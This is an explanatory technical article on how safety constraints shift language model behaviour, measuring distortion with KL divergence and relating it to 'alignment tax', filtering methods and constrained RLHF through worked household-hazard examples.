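# How safety constraints distort AI behaviour, and how the cost in performance is measured

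## What counts as distortion and what counts as cost

A safety constraint is any requirement that rules out or limits harmful outputs from an AI system. Developers place such constraints on nearly every chatbot, image generator and software agent they release, and the constraints change how these systems behave. Some of that change is intended. The rest may be harmless, or it may reduce accuracy, variety or speed, or keep users from getting a straight answer to a reasonable question. Researchers have studied these effects mathematically and by testing real models, but they have used the word "tax" for several different quantities and measured change from several different baselines, so many of their apparent disagreements are about definitions.

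### Where a constraint acts

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt, which is why the same question can get different answers. This distribution is the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule by which a model chooses its output or an agent its action.

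A constraint can change the policy through training. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text like that in books and on the web. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to imitate example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly. RLHF generally adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the model. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) gives the usual reasons: the penalty stabilises training, curbs forgetting and keeps the model producing plausible text.

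A constraint can also sit outside the model. A filter, often a smaller model, reads the user's prompt or the draft response and blocks what it classes as harmful, which changes the text the user sees without changing the filtered model. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) note that a model trained to predict human preferences can serve as a filter as well as a source of reward.

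A third place to apply a constraint is the actions of agents, meaning systems that run code, send emails or spend money. A rule might forbid an agent from deleting files without a person's approval. Blocking one action changes the situation for all the agent's later choices, so a small restriction can reshape a long task.

### Measuring how far behaviour moves

Distortion is the distance between the constrained model's behaviour and that of the reference model, the model without the safety constraint. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a constrained policy $\pi$, a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and responses $y$ to one prompt, the formula is

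$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To compute the KL divergence of the constrained model from the reference model, we draw many responses from the constrained model, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each one is under that model than under the reference model, and average the results. The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

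Suppose a user asks a household assistant how to clean a mouldy shower. The reference model usually suggests diluted bleach or detergent, but one time in ten it recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, which releases poisonous chlorine gas. The table gives invented figures for a thousand replies from the reference model and from three constrained versions of it.

| System | Bleach alone | Detergent | Bleach with vinegar | Refusal | KL from reference (nats) |
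|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 600 | 299 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Filter that redraws a blocked reply | 667 | 332 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Filter that turns a blocked reply into a refusal | 600 | 299 | 0 | 101 | 0.47 |
| Training that steers the model off bleach | 0 | 997 | 0 | 3 | 1.20 |

All three versions remove the dangerous advice completely. The redrawing filter does so with a divergence of 0.11, the smallest that any method could achieve. This minimum is the required distortion. Any divergence above it in the other two versions is excess distortion, caused by the method rather than the constraint.

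Such numbers depend on the order of the two distributions and on the length of the response. With the constrained model first, as in the formula above, the divergence stays finite when a constraint removes a response. In the reverse order, it would be infinite for all three constrained versions, because the reference model sometimes gives a reply that they never give. The logarithms add up token by token, so a long response can accumulate more divergence than a short one even if the shift per token is equally small in both. A figure in nats is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response.

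Askell and colleagues used the same formula for a different purpose. They had a long prompt that made a model behave like a polite assistant, and they trained the model to behave that way without the prompt by minimising its KL divergence from the prompted version. A low KL divergence there means that the training worked, whereas in RLHF it means that training has changed the model only a little.

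### Change and loss

Whether a change was intended is a separate question from whether it removed anything of value. In the shower example, the developers meant to remove the vinegar mixture, and all three systems did so at no loss to anyone. Bleach is also missing from the last row. That change was unintended, and it has a cost, because a user whose detergent has already failed no longer hears about the remedy that might work. An intended change can have a cost too. If a company decided, knowing the consequences, to keep its assistant away from strong acid cleaners altogether, a professional cleaner would lose some good answers.

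Safety training can also change a model in ways that don't matter to users. Suppose the reference model begins half its replies with "To clean" and half with "You can clean", and after safety training it always uses the first. If nothing else changed, no user would be worse off, but the trained model would be 0.69 nats from the reference, further than either filter in the table.

A constraint can also cause a serious loss with little average divergence. Suppose it makes a model always refuse one harmless question in a set of a thousand, and leaves its responses to the rest unchanged. If the reference model refused that question with probability 0.001, the divergence on it is about 6.9 nats, but the average over the whole set is only about 0.007, even though anyone who needs that answer can no longer get it. KL divergence measures distortion but not the value of what was lost, so safety cost,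 the loss of useful performance that a constraint causes, must be measured separately.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, observe that aligned models often produce outputs that lack diversity. They measure the narrowing with a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next steps as the text unfolds. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, re-examine earlier reports of reduced diversity and conclude that quality control and the combining of information largely explain the apparent drop. The aligned models left out irrelevant and unhelpful material, and their longer responses covered what the base model had spread over several. This is probably an improvement for someone who reads one answer, but it might not be for a novelist who asks for fifty different plots, so a measure of diversity alone can't show whether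 the change is a loss.

### Changed from what?

Every figure for distortion or cost depends on a baseline, and at least three are in use: the pretrained model, a model that developers have tuned without safety data to follow instructions, and the finished model with its filters switched off.

Safety work often appears to leave performance unchanged or even improve it when the baseline is the pretrained model. A pretrained model asked about a mouldy shower may just continue with more questions like those on a household forum, and nearly any assistant does better. But the gain comes mostly from learning to answer questions, and it can hide a real loss from the safety examples mixed into the same training. The instruction-tuned baseline separates these effects, so it is the natural choice for measuring how much safety training reduces performance. It is also the hardest baseline to obtain, since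 a developer may have no other reason to build such a model. Switching off the filters isolates their effect, because the "unconstrained" version still includes whatever training had already done to the model.

Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, used more than one baseline in his short essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). His definition of an alignment tax compares an aligned model with the "unaligned pretrained model". On that comparison he found a strongly negative tax on everyday usability, meaning that alignment made the model more usable. He cited human evaluations in which people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, to the pretrained GPT-3 with 175 billion, but added that this result took no account of content restrictions. To assess those, he compared OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 with what the same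 model could have done without its safety mitigations, and saw a positive tax, which is compatible with the first result because the baseline is different.

The term "reference" can mislead because the fixed reference model in RLHF is commonly the one that reinforcement learning started from, and it may already have learned refusals from supervised fine-tuning. The divergence that engineers record during RLHF then leaves out any changes from earlier training.

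Even a comparison that holds the model fixed can change more than one thing at once. Askell and colleagues ran the same models with and without their assistant prompt, but the prompted runs also presented each problem as a conversation between a human and an assistant. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they found that formatting choices changed scores much more than the prompt did. None of the fourteen sample conversations in the prompt showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, so they measured something closer to the effect of a helpful manner than to the effect of a safety constraint in the strict sense.

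### The language of taxes

The older name for safety cost is "alignment tax". Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent. In *Aligning adds time*, Yudkowsky argued that a careful project to build an advanced aligned AI would by default take at least 50% longer than a project cutting every corner, or two years longer, whichever was less. He argued mostly by analogy with other engineering that must not fail, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch.

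By 2021, researchers were using the term for losses in test scores. Askell and colleagues described a general worry that alignment may impose a "tax" on performance, leaving aligned models weaker than "raw or unaligned models". They checked for this on coding and language tests and found little or no drop in the larger models' scores.

Leike's essay distinguished these meanings. A performance tax is a fall in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. He roughly guessed that InstructGPT's development tax was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. The time-to-deployment tax had been about nine months for GPT-3 and had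 since fallen to about three, because his team could reuse data and code. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly sorts alignment proposals by performance, cost and date.

Leike also suggested a common unit for performance taxes, the extra computing a model needs at the time of use to recover its lost performance. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing and the tax is 100%. He put the tax at 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong linkpost to Leike's essay objected that the total computing would be 130% of the original, which makes the tax 30%. The commenter is right unless the four answers come on top of a first attempt. Extra attempts help only where the model sometimes produces the answer in question, so they cannot recover advice that training has removed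 entirely, a limit that Leike's examples do not show.

Leike argues that how much a tax matters depends on who bears it. A 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can switch to a rival. A far larger tax is tolerable for AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

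Development and deployment taxes can arise without any distortion, since a developer may spend months on tests and then release the model unchanged. Leike stressed that performance taxes can be negative, but the scale on LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page runs from "No Tax", where alignment loses nothing, to "Max Tax", where it loses everything, with no place for a model that alignment has improved. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, complains that researchers still use the term informally for some loss of capability, measure it as a difference in benchmark scores, and have never defined it mathematically.

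"Distortion" is a less established term. The phrase "alignment-induced distortion" comes from a preprint that Scott and Cisneros posted on Zenodo in 2026, and a companion preprint by Cisneros and Scott defines it through the divergence between raw and constrained output distributions. Neither preprint has been peer reviewed, and neither abstract reports any measurements, so they provide no evidence about the size of the effect. *Distortion of AI Alignment* uses the word in a different sense, social-choice distortion, which is a worst-case ratio from voting theory that concerns how well a method serves users on average.

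### What theory, experiment and observation can settle

Some questions can be answered without data. For example, it follows from the definition of KL divergence that any method of removing the vinegar mixture from the shower example produces a divergence of at least about 0.11 nats. Most theoretical results depend on further assumptions. Young's results assume that a model represents safety and capability as straight-line directions in its internal activity, which has to be tested for each model. Young lists several earlier experiments that fit the theory but does not count them as evidence, because many other theories would fit them equally well.

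A controlled experiment can attribute a loss in performance to a constraint if the constraint is the only difference between the two systems compared. But the result may not hold for other constraints. Askell and colleagues found that their prompt caused little loss in performance in large models, but warned that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance.

Deployed products show what users actually experience, but training, filters and usage rules all act together in them, so the causes are hard to separate. Leike observed that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two rivals of DALL·E 2, launched with fewer safety mitigations and were more widely adopted. He called this only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways.

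## The smallest change that satisfies a constraint

The 0.11 nats of distortion required in the shower example is one case of a general result about constraints that a model must satisfy every time. The model closest to the reference in KL divergence, among all those that never give an unsafe response, is the reference model conditioned on safety. This model is made by removing the reference model's unsafe responses and scaling up the probabilities of the safe ones in proportion. Its KL divergence from the reference depends only on how often the reference model was already safe.

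Mathematicians call this closest distribution the information projection, or I-projection. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) credits it to a 1975 paper by Imre Csiszár and uses it to represent a regulator who corrects AI-generated information with the smallest possible change. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) adopts it as the ideal for a language model that must meet some requirement in every output.

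### Required and excess distortion

The derivation takes a few lines. Let $S$ be the set of safe responses to a prompt, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that the reference model gives one of them. The conditioned model $g$ divides the probability of every safe response by $\alpha$ and gives the others zero:

$$g(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\alpha} \ \text{ for } y \in S, \qquad g(y) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

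Now take any policy $\pi$ that never gives an unsafe response. Every response it can give lies in $S$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = \alpha\, g(y)$, so

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y \in S} \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\alpha\, g(y)} = D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, g) - \ln \alpha$$

If $\pi$ is $g$ itself, the first term on the right vanishes, which leaves $D_{KL}(g \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\ln\alpha$. Putting that back gives

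$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, g)}_{\text{excess}} + \underbrace{D_{KL}(g \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{required}}$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So no safe policy can have a divergence from the reference smaller than $-\ln\alpha$, and only $g$ reaches that minimum. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to safety training, where the "excess" comes from training a model on examples it would not have written itself.

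The required distortion is 0.01 nats if 1% of the reference model's responses are unsafe, 0.69 nats if half are, and 6.9 nats if 999 in 1,000 are. A model that almost always complies with requests for bomb recipes is close to the last case. Making it refuse them requires a large distortion, but doesn't make the model less useful to legitimate users. If the reference model never gives a safe response, every safe policy is infinitely far from it.

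Most methods enforce the constraint and otherwise try to stay close to the original model, rather than aim for the most useful safe model. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, explain that they do this because a system usually can't score a response's usefulness while generating it. Kim and colleagues add that conditioning a model on the constraint preserves the relative probability of any two permitted responses. If a model is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa, and the constraint permits both sentences, it is still 100 times more likely to do so afterwards.

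### Four replies about a blocked drain

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the reference model has four possible replies. It has a 0.2 probability of recommending a combination of two chemical drain cleaners, which can react violently. It recommends a single cleaner with probability 0.5 and boiling water with probability 0.2, and it refuses with probability 0.1. Utility measures only how well the reply clears the drain, and the constraint accounts for danger. The combined cleaners have a utility of 1, a single cleaner 0.9, boiling water 0.4 and a refusal 0.

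| Version | Two cleaners | One cleaner | Boiling water | Refusal | KL from reference (nats) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Hazard removed, rest scaled up | 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.223 | 0.6625 |
| Hazard turned into refusals | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.330 | 0.53 |
| Hazard halved | 0.1 | 0.5625 | 0.225 | 0.1125 | 0.037 | 0.696 |

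The reference model is safe with probability 0.8, so the smallest distortion that satisfies the constraint is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.223 nats. Removing the hazardous reply and scaling up the probabilities of the others produces exactly this distortion and lowers expected utility by 0.0675. Turning the hazardous reply into a refusal is just as safe, but it produces a distortion of 0.330 nats, of which 0.106 is excess, and lowers utility by 0.20. About two thirds of that loss comes from the choice of method, since removing the reply would have met the constraint with a loss of 0.0675.

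Excess distortion can be useful. A model that recommended a single cleaner every time would also be perfectly safe. It would be 0.693 nats from the reference model, 0.470 of them excess, but its expected utility would be 0.9, higher than the reference model's. The conditioned model is the safe model closest to the reference, but it may not be the best one. Finding the best one means optimising a reward under the constraint, which requires knowing the utilities.

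### Limits that tolerate some risk

Many safety requirements limit how often something happens instead of forbidding it. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats such a requirement as a cap on an average score, such as a toxicity classifier's, and looks for the policy closest to the reference policy among those that stay under the cap.

The solution is an exponential tilt. If $h(y)$ is the hazard score of a response, the nearest policy has the form

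$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{-\lambda h(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. A response with twice the hazard score has its probability multiplied by the same factor twice over. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), whose subject is a sampling method rather than safety, contains a short proof. For any policy $\pi$, expanding the divergence from $q$ gives

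$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[h] - \ln Z$$

Among all $\pi$ whose average hazard is no higher than that of $q$, the right-hand side is smallest when $\pi$ equals $q$. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the probability of responses with any hazard goes to zero, and the tilt becomes conditioning on zero hazard.

In the drain example, a hazardous reply scores 1 and any other reply 0. Halving the hazard from 0.2 to 0.1 takes a $\lambda$ of 0.81 and produces a divergence of only 0.037 nats, a sixth of the divergence from removing the hazard altogether. Going from 1% to none adds 0.042 nats, more than going from 20% to 10%. Halving the hazard lowers utility by 0.034, exactly half the loss from removing it. Divergence and utility loss can therefore follow quite different curves even when $\lambda$ controls both.

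Soft limits also matter for judging trained models. Kim and colleagues point out that fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so a fine-tuned model can still produce, however rarely, anything the original could. The split for absolute constraints doesn't work for such a model, because the model is infinitely far from $g$. The tilt can serve as the baseline instead. If training has reduced the rate of hazardous drain advice to 1%, the nearest policy with that rate is 0.181 nats from the reference, and any divergence beyond that is more than the 1% rate requires.

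*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of limit. It combines a capable model that may reproduce copyrighted books with a weaker, safe model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, it uses the distribution closest to the capable model's that stays within a set number of nats of the safe model's. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two, which is again an exponential tilt. The penalty on a token is the logarithm of how many times more likely the capable model makes it than the safe model does. Because divergences add from token to token, the per-token limits add up to a guaranteed limit for the whole response, and the system can carry unused allowance forward. The method needs a safe model that hasn't memorised the same books, but it doesn't need a classifier to recognise copying.

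### Filtering token by token

The simplest way to sample from the conditioned model is rejection sampling, which means drawing whole responses from the reference until one passes the safety check. This takes $1/\alpha$ draws on average. For the drain question that is 1.25 draws, a 25% performance tax when measured in extra computing, as Leike does. But Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that acceptable responses can be so rare that the method becomes impractical. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-2B, a small open model, had to write 30 tokens containing the word "amazing", and only about one draw in 435 did.

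A method that needs less computation intervenes while the model generates text. At each step, it gives zero probability to any token that cannot lead to an acceptable response and scales up the rest. Dang and colleagues report that AI companies widely use this method, called token masking, in products that must output a fixed data format, such as JSON. Masking can ensure that every finished response follows the rules, but it generally gives those responses different probabilities than the conditioned model does.

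A simpler model for the mouldy shower treats each phrase as one token. With probability 0.9 it begins "Mix bleach with", then adds "vinegar" nine times in ten and "water" otherwise. With probability 0.1 it outputs "Use detergent", which is always safe. Token masking doesn't block "Mix bleach with", because the harmless "water" could still follow. It only removes "vinegar" at the next step, so 90% of replies now recommend bleach and water. In the reference model, the safe replies are bleach and water with probability 0.09 and detergent with probability 0.1. Conditioning keeps that ratio, so 0.09/0.19, or 47%, of its replies recommend bleach and water.

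Both methods start from the same model and end with only safe replies. They differ in where the divergence arises:

| Method | Probability of "Mix bleach with" | KL at the first token | Expected KL at the second | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token masking | 0.90 | 0 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| Conditioning | 0.47 | 0.57 | 1.09 | 1.66 |

Conditioning changes the first token's probabilities, which avoids a much larger change later. Masking leaves them unchanged and has 0.41 nats of excess distortion, even though it makes the smallest possible change at each step. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that to reproduce conditioning one token at a time, a system must multiply each token's probability by the chance that the reference model would finish safely after that token, and then rescale. Here that chance is 0.1 after "Mix bleach with" and 1 after "Use detergent".

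The distortion can be severe even for a trivial rule. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that is equally likely to write any of 17 permitted strings, only one of which, 00000, begins with a zero. Masking produces that string half the time, because it ignores how many strings could follow each first digit. Conditioning would produce it one time in 17. Safety rules probably have the same problem. A writer can nearly always steer a dangerous-looking opening back to something harmless, so a mask that blocks only openings with no permitted continuation will act very late. Kim and colleagues imagine a ban on the word "malaria". A masked model would begin a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something as often as before, and then have to name another disease. The conditioned model would begin such a sentence less often.

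Reddy and colleagues call masking's total expected divergence over a response the "projection tax". If the permitted tokens at a step have combined probability $\alpha_t$, masking there adds $\ln(1/\alpha_t)$ nats. The total includes the distortion that the constraint itself requires, so a high tax doesn't prove that masking distorts more than necessary. In their simplest example, a model must open with a fixed run of JSON symbols before giving its answer. Every permitted output shares that opening, so masking and conditioning give the same distribution over answers, provided the closing symbols are equally likely after each answer. The model may still answer badly, presumably because it couldn't work the problem out first. When Reddy and colleagues let a one-billion-parameter model write an unconstrained draft first, the share of its answers to school maths problems that were both correct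 and properly formatted rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. The draft moves the reference distribution itself closer to what the format requires.

In some cases no practical model can reproduce the conditioned distribution token by token. Kim and colleagues prove this assuming that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. They construct a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a constraint that accepts only correct solutions. A token-by-token model of the conditioned distribution could write only puzzles that have solutions, so it would have to determine whether a puzzle has a solution before writing any of that solution. Everyday safety rules may be easier than this constructed case. For example, if the constraint only fixes the opening words of a response, a model can reproduce the conditioned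 distribution exactly.

Approximations can come close to the conditioned distribution. Dang and colleagues fit a simpler statistical model to the language model and use it to estimate the chance of an acceptable ending. Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, trains a model to imitate the conditioned distribution and applies rejection sampling to its output. On the "amazing" task, GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6%, so a success took about 2.4 draws on average instead of 435. The divergence of the conditioned distribution from GUARD's output was 0.633 nats, compared with 6.06 for a crude sampler that forced "amazing" as the last token if it had not yet appeared. (These figures are not excess distortion as defined above, because they put the conditioned distribution first rather than second.) Asking the model to use the word also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts were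 less varied and "amazing" tended to appear near the beginning.

### From divergence to lost utility

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much utility a given divergence can cost. For any utility $u$ between 0 and 1,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u]\,\right| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The limit for the conditioned drain model is 0.33, about five times the actual loss of 0.07. When the divergence is above 2 nats, the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so the guarantee is useless. A 200-token response reaches 2 nats with an average divergence of only 0.01 nats per token.

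The conditioned model has a tighter limit. Lee and colleagues show that its total variation from the reference, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, equals the share of responses that the filter removes. No score that ranges from 0 to 1 can change by more than that share, so the drain model can lose at most 0.2. Replacing the hazardous reply with a refusal has the same total variation and loses the full 0.2, because the hazardous reply has the highest utility and the refusal has the lowest.

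For the conditioned model, the exact loss in expected utility is the share of responses removed, multiplied by the difference in average utility between the unsafe responses and the safe ones. In the drain example that is 0.2 × (1 − 0.6625), or 0.0675. The difference is negative if the unsafe responses are less useful on average, and removing them then raises expected utility. If the combined cleaners had scored only 0.3, for example, removing them would have raised it from 0.59 to 0.6625, with the divergence still at 0.223 nats. The utility lost to a well-made filter therefore depends on how helpful the unsafe responses are compared with the safe ones.

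Lee and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how well divergence predicts losses in practice. Their method restores safety to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A frozen copy of the model generates the training examples, and a safety classifier discards those it judges unsafe. For harmless prompts, this makes the conditioned model the training target, with no excess distortion. Other methods use examples from a larger "teacher" model, which generally add some excess distortion.

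The authors compared the perplexity of the safety data from several methods, meaning roughly how many equally likely options the original model would have faced at each token. Perplexity also rises with the variety of the data, so it tracks divergence only loosely. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it was 1.55 for the self-generated data and 7.35 for data from a teacher-based method called STAR-1. But average reasoning accuracy, which was 64.9% before training, was 64.4% after training on self-generated data and 65.0% after STAR-1. STAR-1 may have changed the model less than the mismatch suggests because it uses only a thousand examples. However, when Lee and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on data from a similarly sized model of another family, its accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points. Training data that are unfamiliar to the model may signal a risk of lost accuracy, but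 they are a poor guide to the size of the loss.

Trying to avoid all unnecessary change can also leave a model no safer. A compliant model rarely gives safe responses to harmful prompts, so Lee and colleagues prefix an instruction to refuse, which produces more safe examples to train on but changes their relative probabilities. When they left the instruction out, they sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five passed the classifier. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time would be kept only about 3% of the time. Training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the resulting data barely changed its safety. The average of its harmful-response and over-refusal rates went from 19.6% to 21.3%, compared with 4.5% when the instruction was included.

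### Averages over prompts and imperfect tests

All these results apply to a single prompt, but researchers usually report an average over many prompts, which can hide a large change on a few. An average of 0.022 nats could come from a filter that removes 2.2% of the responses to every prompt, or from one that removes 89% of the responses to one prompt in a hundred and leaves the rest unchanged. The average also depends on the choice of prompts, so adding harmful requests to the test set raises the average required distortion even if the model stays the same.

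One remedy is to set a separate limit for each prompt, as He and colleagues do. They also try replacing KL divergence, which averages over the responses to a prompt, with a worst-case measure: the logarithm of the largest factor by which any response becomes more likely. In the drain example, conditioning multiplies the probability of every safe reply by 1.25, so the worst case is 0.223 nats, the same as the average. Replacing the hazardous replies with refusals makes refusals three times as likely, so the worst case is 1.10 nats, while the average is 0.330. In their tests, the worst-case measure gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency, but a worse one for factual accuracy.

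The mathematics also assumes a perfect test of what is unsafe. Suppose the drain filter misclassifies the advice to use a single cleaner as the dangerous mixture and removes both. Only boiling water and refusals remain, the divergence is 1.204 nats, and expected utility drops to 0.27. All of that distortion counts as required under the filter's labels, but 0.981 nats of it are excess because the single-cleaner advice was safe. If the filter instead misses the dangerous reply, the required distortion appears to be zero and the model appears to have been safe from the start.

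Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD will produce undesirable text if its filter misclassifies the output, and Lee and colleagues say that their classifier limits the quality of their training data. Lee and colleagues also used versions of the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, both to select the training examples and to count harmful responses afterwards, so their results would also leave out any kind of harm that it consistently fails to detect.

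## How much reward a constraint costs

The safe model closest to the reference may not be the most useful safe model, as the drain question showed. Finding the most useful one takes two scores for every response, a reward $r$ for helpfulness and a cost $c$ for harm. Developers usually get them from a reward model and a cost model, which learn from people's comparisons of responses. They then look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep expected harm within a limit $b$, with RLHF's usual charge for moving away from the reference:

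$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le b$$

The regularised objective is the reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model, which is the model at the start of this stage of training. In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied constrained optimisation to language models under the name Safe RLHF.

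### Turning the limit into a penalty

The problem becomes easier if a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of harm replaces the limit. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y) - \lambda c(y))/\beta}}{Z_\lambda}$$

where $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove this by taking the logarithm of the formula and averaging it under any other policy $\pi$, which gives

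$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \lambda c] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z_\lambda - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second lowers the total unless $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the solution. If all rewards are equal, $\pi_\lambda$ is the exponential tilt from the previous section, with strength $\lambda/\beta$.

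The right $\lambda$ minimises $g(\lambda) = \beta \ln Z_\lambda + \lambda b$, averaged over prompts. For any $\lambda \ge 0$, no policy that respects the limit can have a regularised objective above $g(\lambda)$, because its expected penalty is at most $\lambda b$. If the policy $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ has expected harm of exactly $b$ at some value $\lambda^*$, its objective equals $g(\lambda^*)$, so it is the best permitted policy. Strong duality means that the lowest of these upper bounds equals the best objective that a permitted policy can achieve.

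Strong duality holds if some policy has expected harm strictly below the limit, a requirement known as Slater's condition. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that such a policy is usually easy to find, since a model that refuses anything doubtful meets the requirement.

### An example with two responses

Suppose the reference model gives a risky response and a safe one with probability 0.5 each. The risky response has reward 1 and harm 1, the safe one has reward 0.6 and harm 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Expected harm therefore equals the probability of the risky response. With no limit on harm, the reward difference of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the risky response by $e^{0.4/0.2}$, or 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.88.

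| Limit on expected harm | λ | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (harm reaches 0.88) | 0 | 0.952 | 0.328 | 0.887 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.680 | 0.193 | 0.641 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.620 | 0.495 | 0.521 |
| 0.01 | 1.32 | 0.604 | 0.637 | 0.477 |
| 0 | no finite value | 0.600 | 0.693 | 0.461 |

A limit of 0.2 lowers expected reward from 0.952 to 0.680. The constrained model is 0.193 nats from the reference, closer than the model trained on reward alone (0.328 nats), but it is 1.23 nats from that reward-only model. Multiplying that last distance by $\beta$ gives 0.245, which, before rounding, equals the fall in the regularised objective from 0.887 to 0.641. They match because, by the identity above with $\lambda$ set to zero, the constrained optimum is the permitted policy nearest to the reward-only model,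 and the loss in the objective is $\beta$ times the required distortion from that model.

Economists would call $\lambda$ a shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable objective improves as the limit loosens. Raising the limit from 0.20 to 0.21 improves the objective by about 0.0067, or 0.67 per unit of harm. Reward alone rises by only 0.004, and the rest comes from a smaller KL penalty, because the model moves back towards the reference's even split. Reward rises by 0.4 per unit of permitted harm in every row of the table, while $\lambda$ ranges from zero to infinity. So $\lambda$ measures the change in the regularised objective, and treating it as the helpfulness lost per unit of harm would give wrong answers at nearly every limit.

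At a limit of zero, Slater's condition fails because no response has negative harm. The best policy is then the reference policy conditioned on safety, which no finite $\lambda$ produces. For limits that satisfy the condition, Wachi and colleagues give an upper bound on $\lambda^*$. For any policy that is safer than required, $\lambda^*$ is at most the difference between the best permitted objective and that policy's objective, divided by the policy's safety margin. With a limit of 0.2, always giving the safe response has a margin of 0.2 and an objective of 0.461, which gives an upper bound of 0.90, compared with the actual $\lambda^*$ of 0.68.

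Developers who set $\lambda$ by hand enforce a limit they haven't chosen. If they guessed 1 in this example, harm would fall to 0.047 and reward to 0.619, although the harm limit of 0.2 allowed a reward of 0.680.

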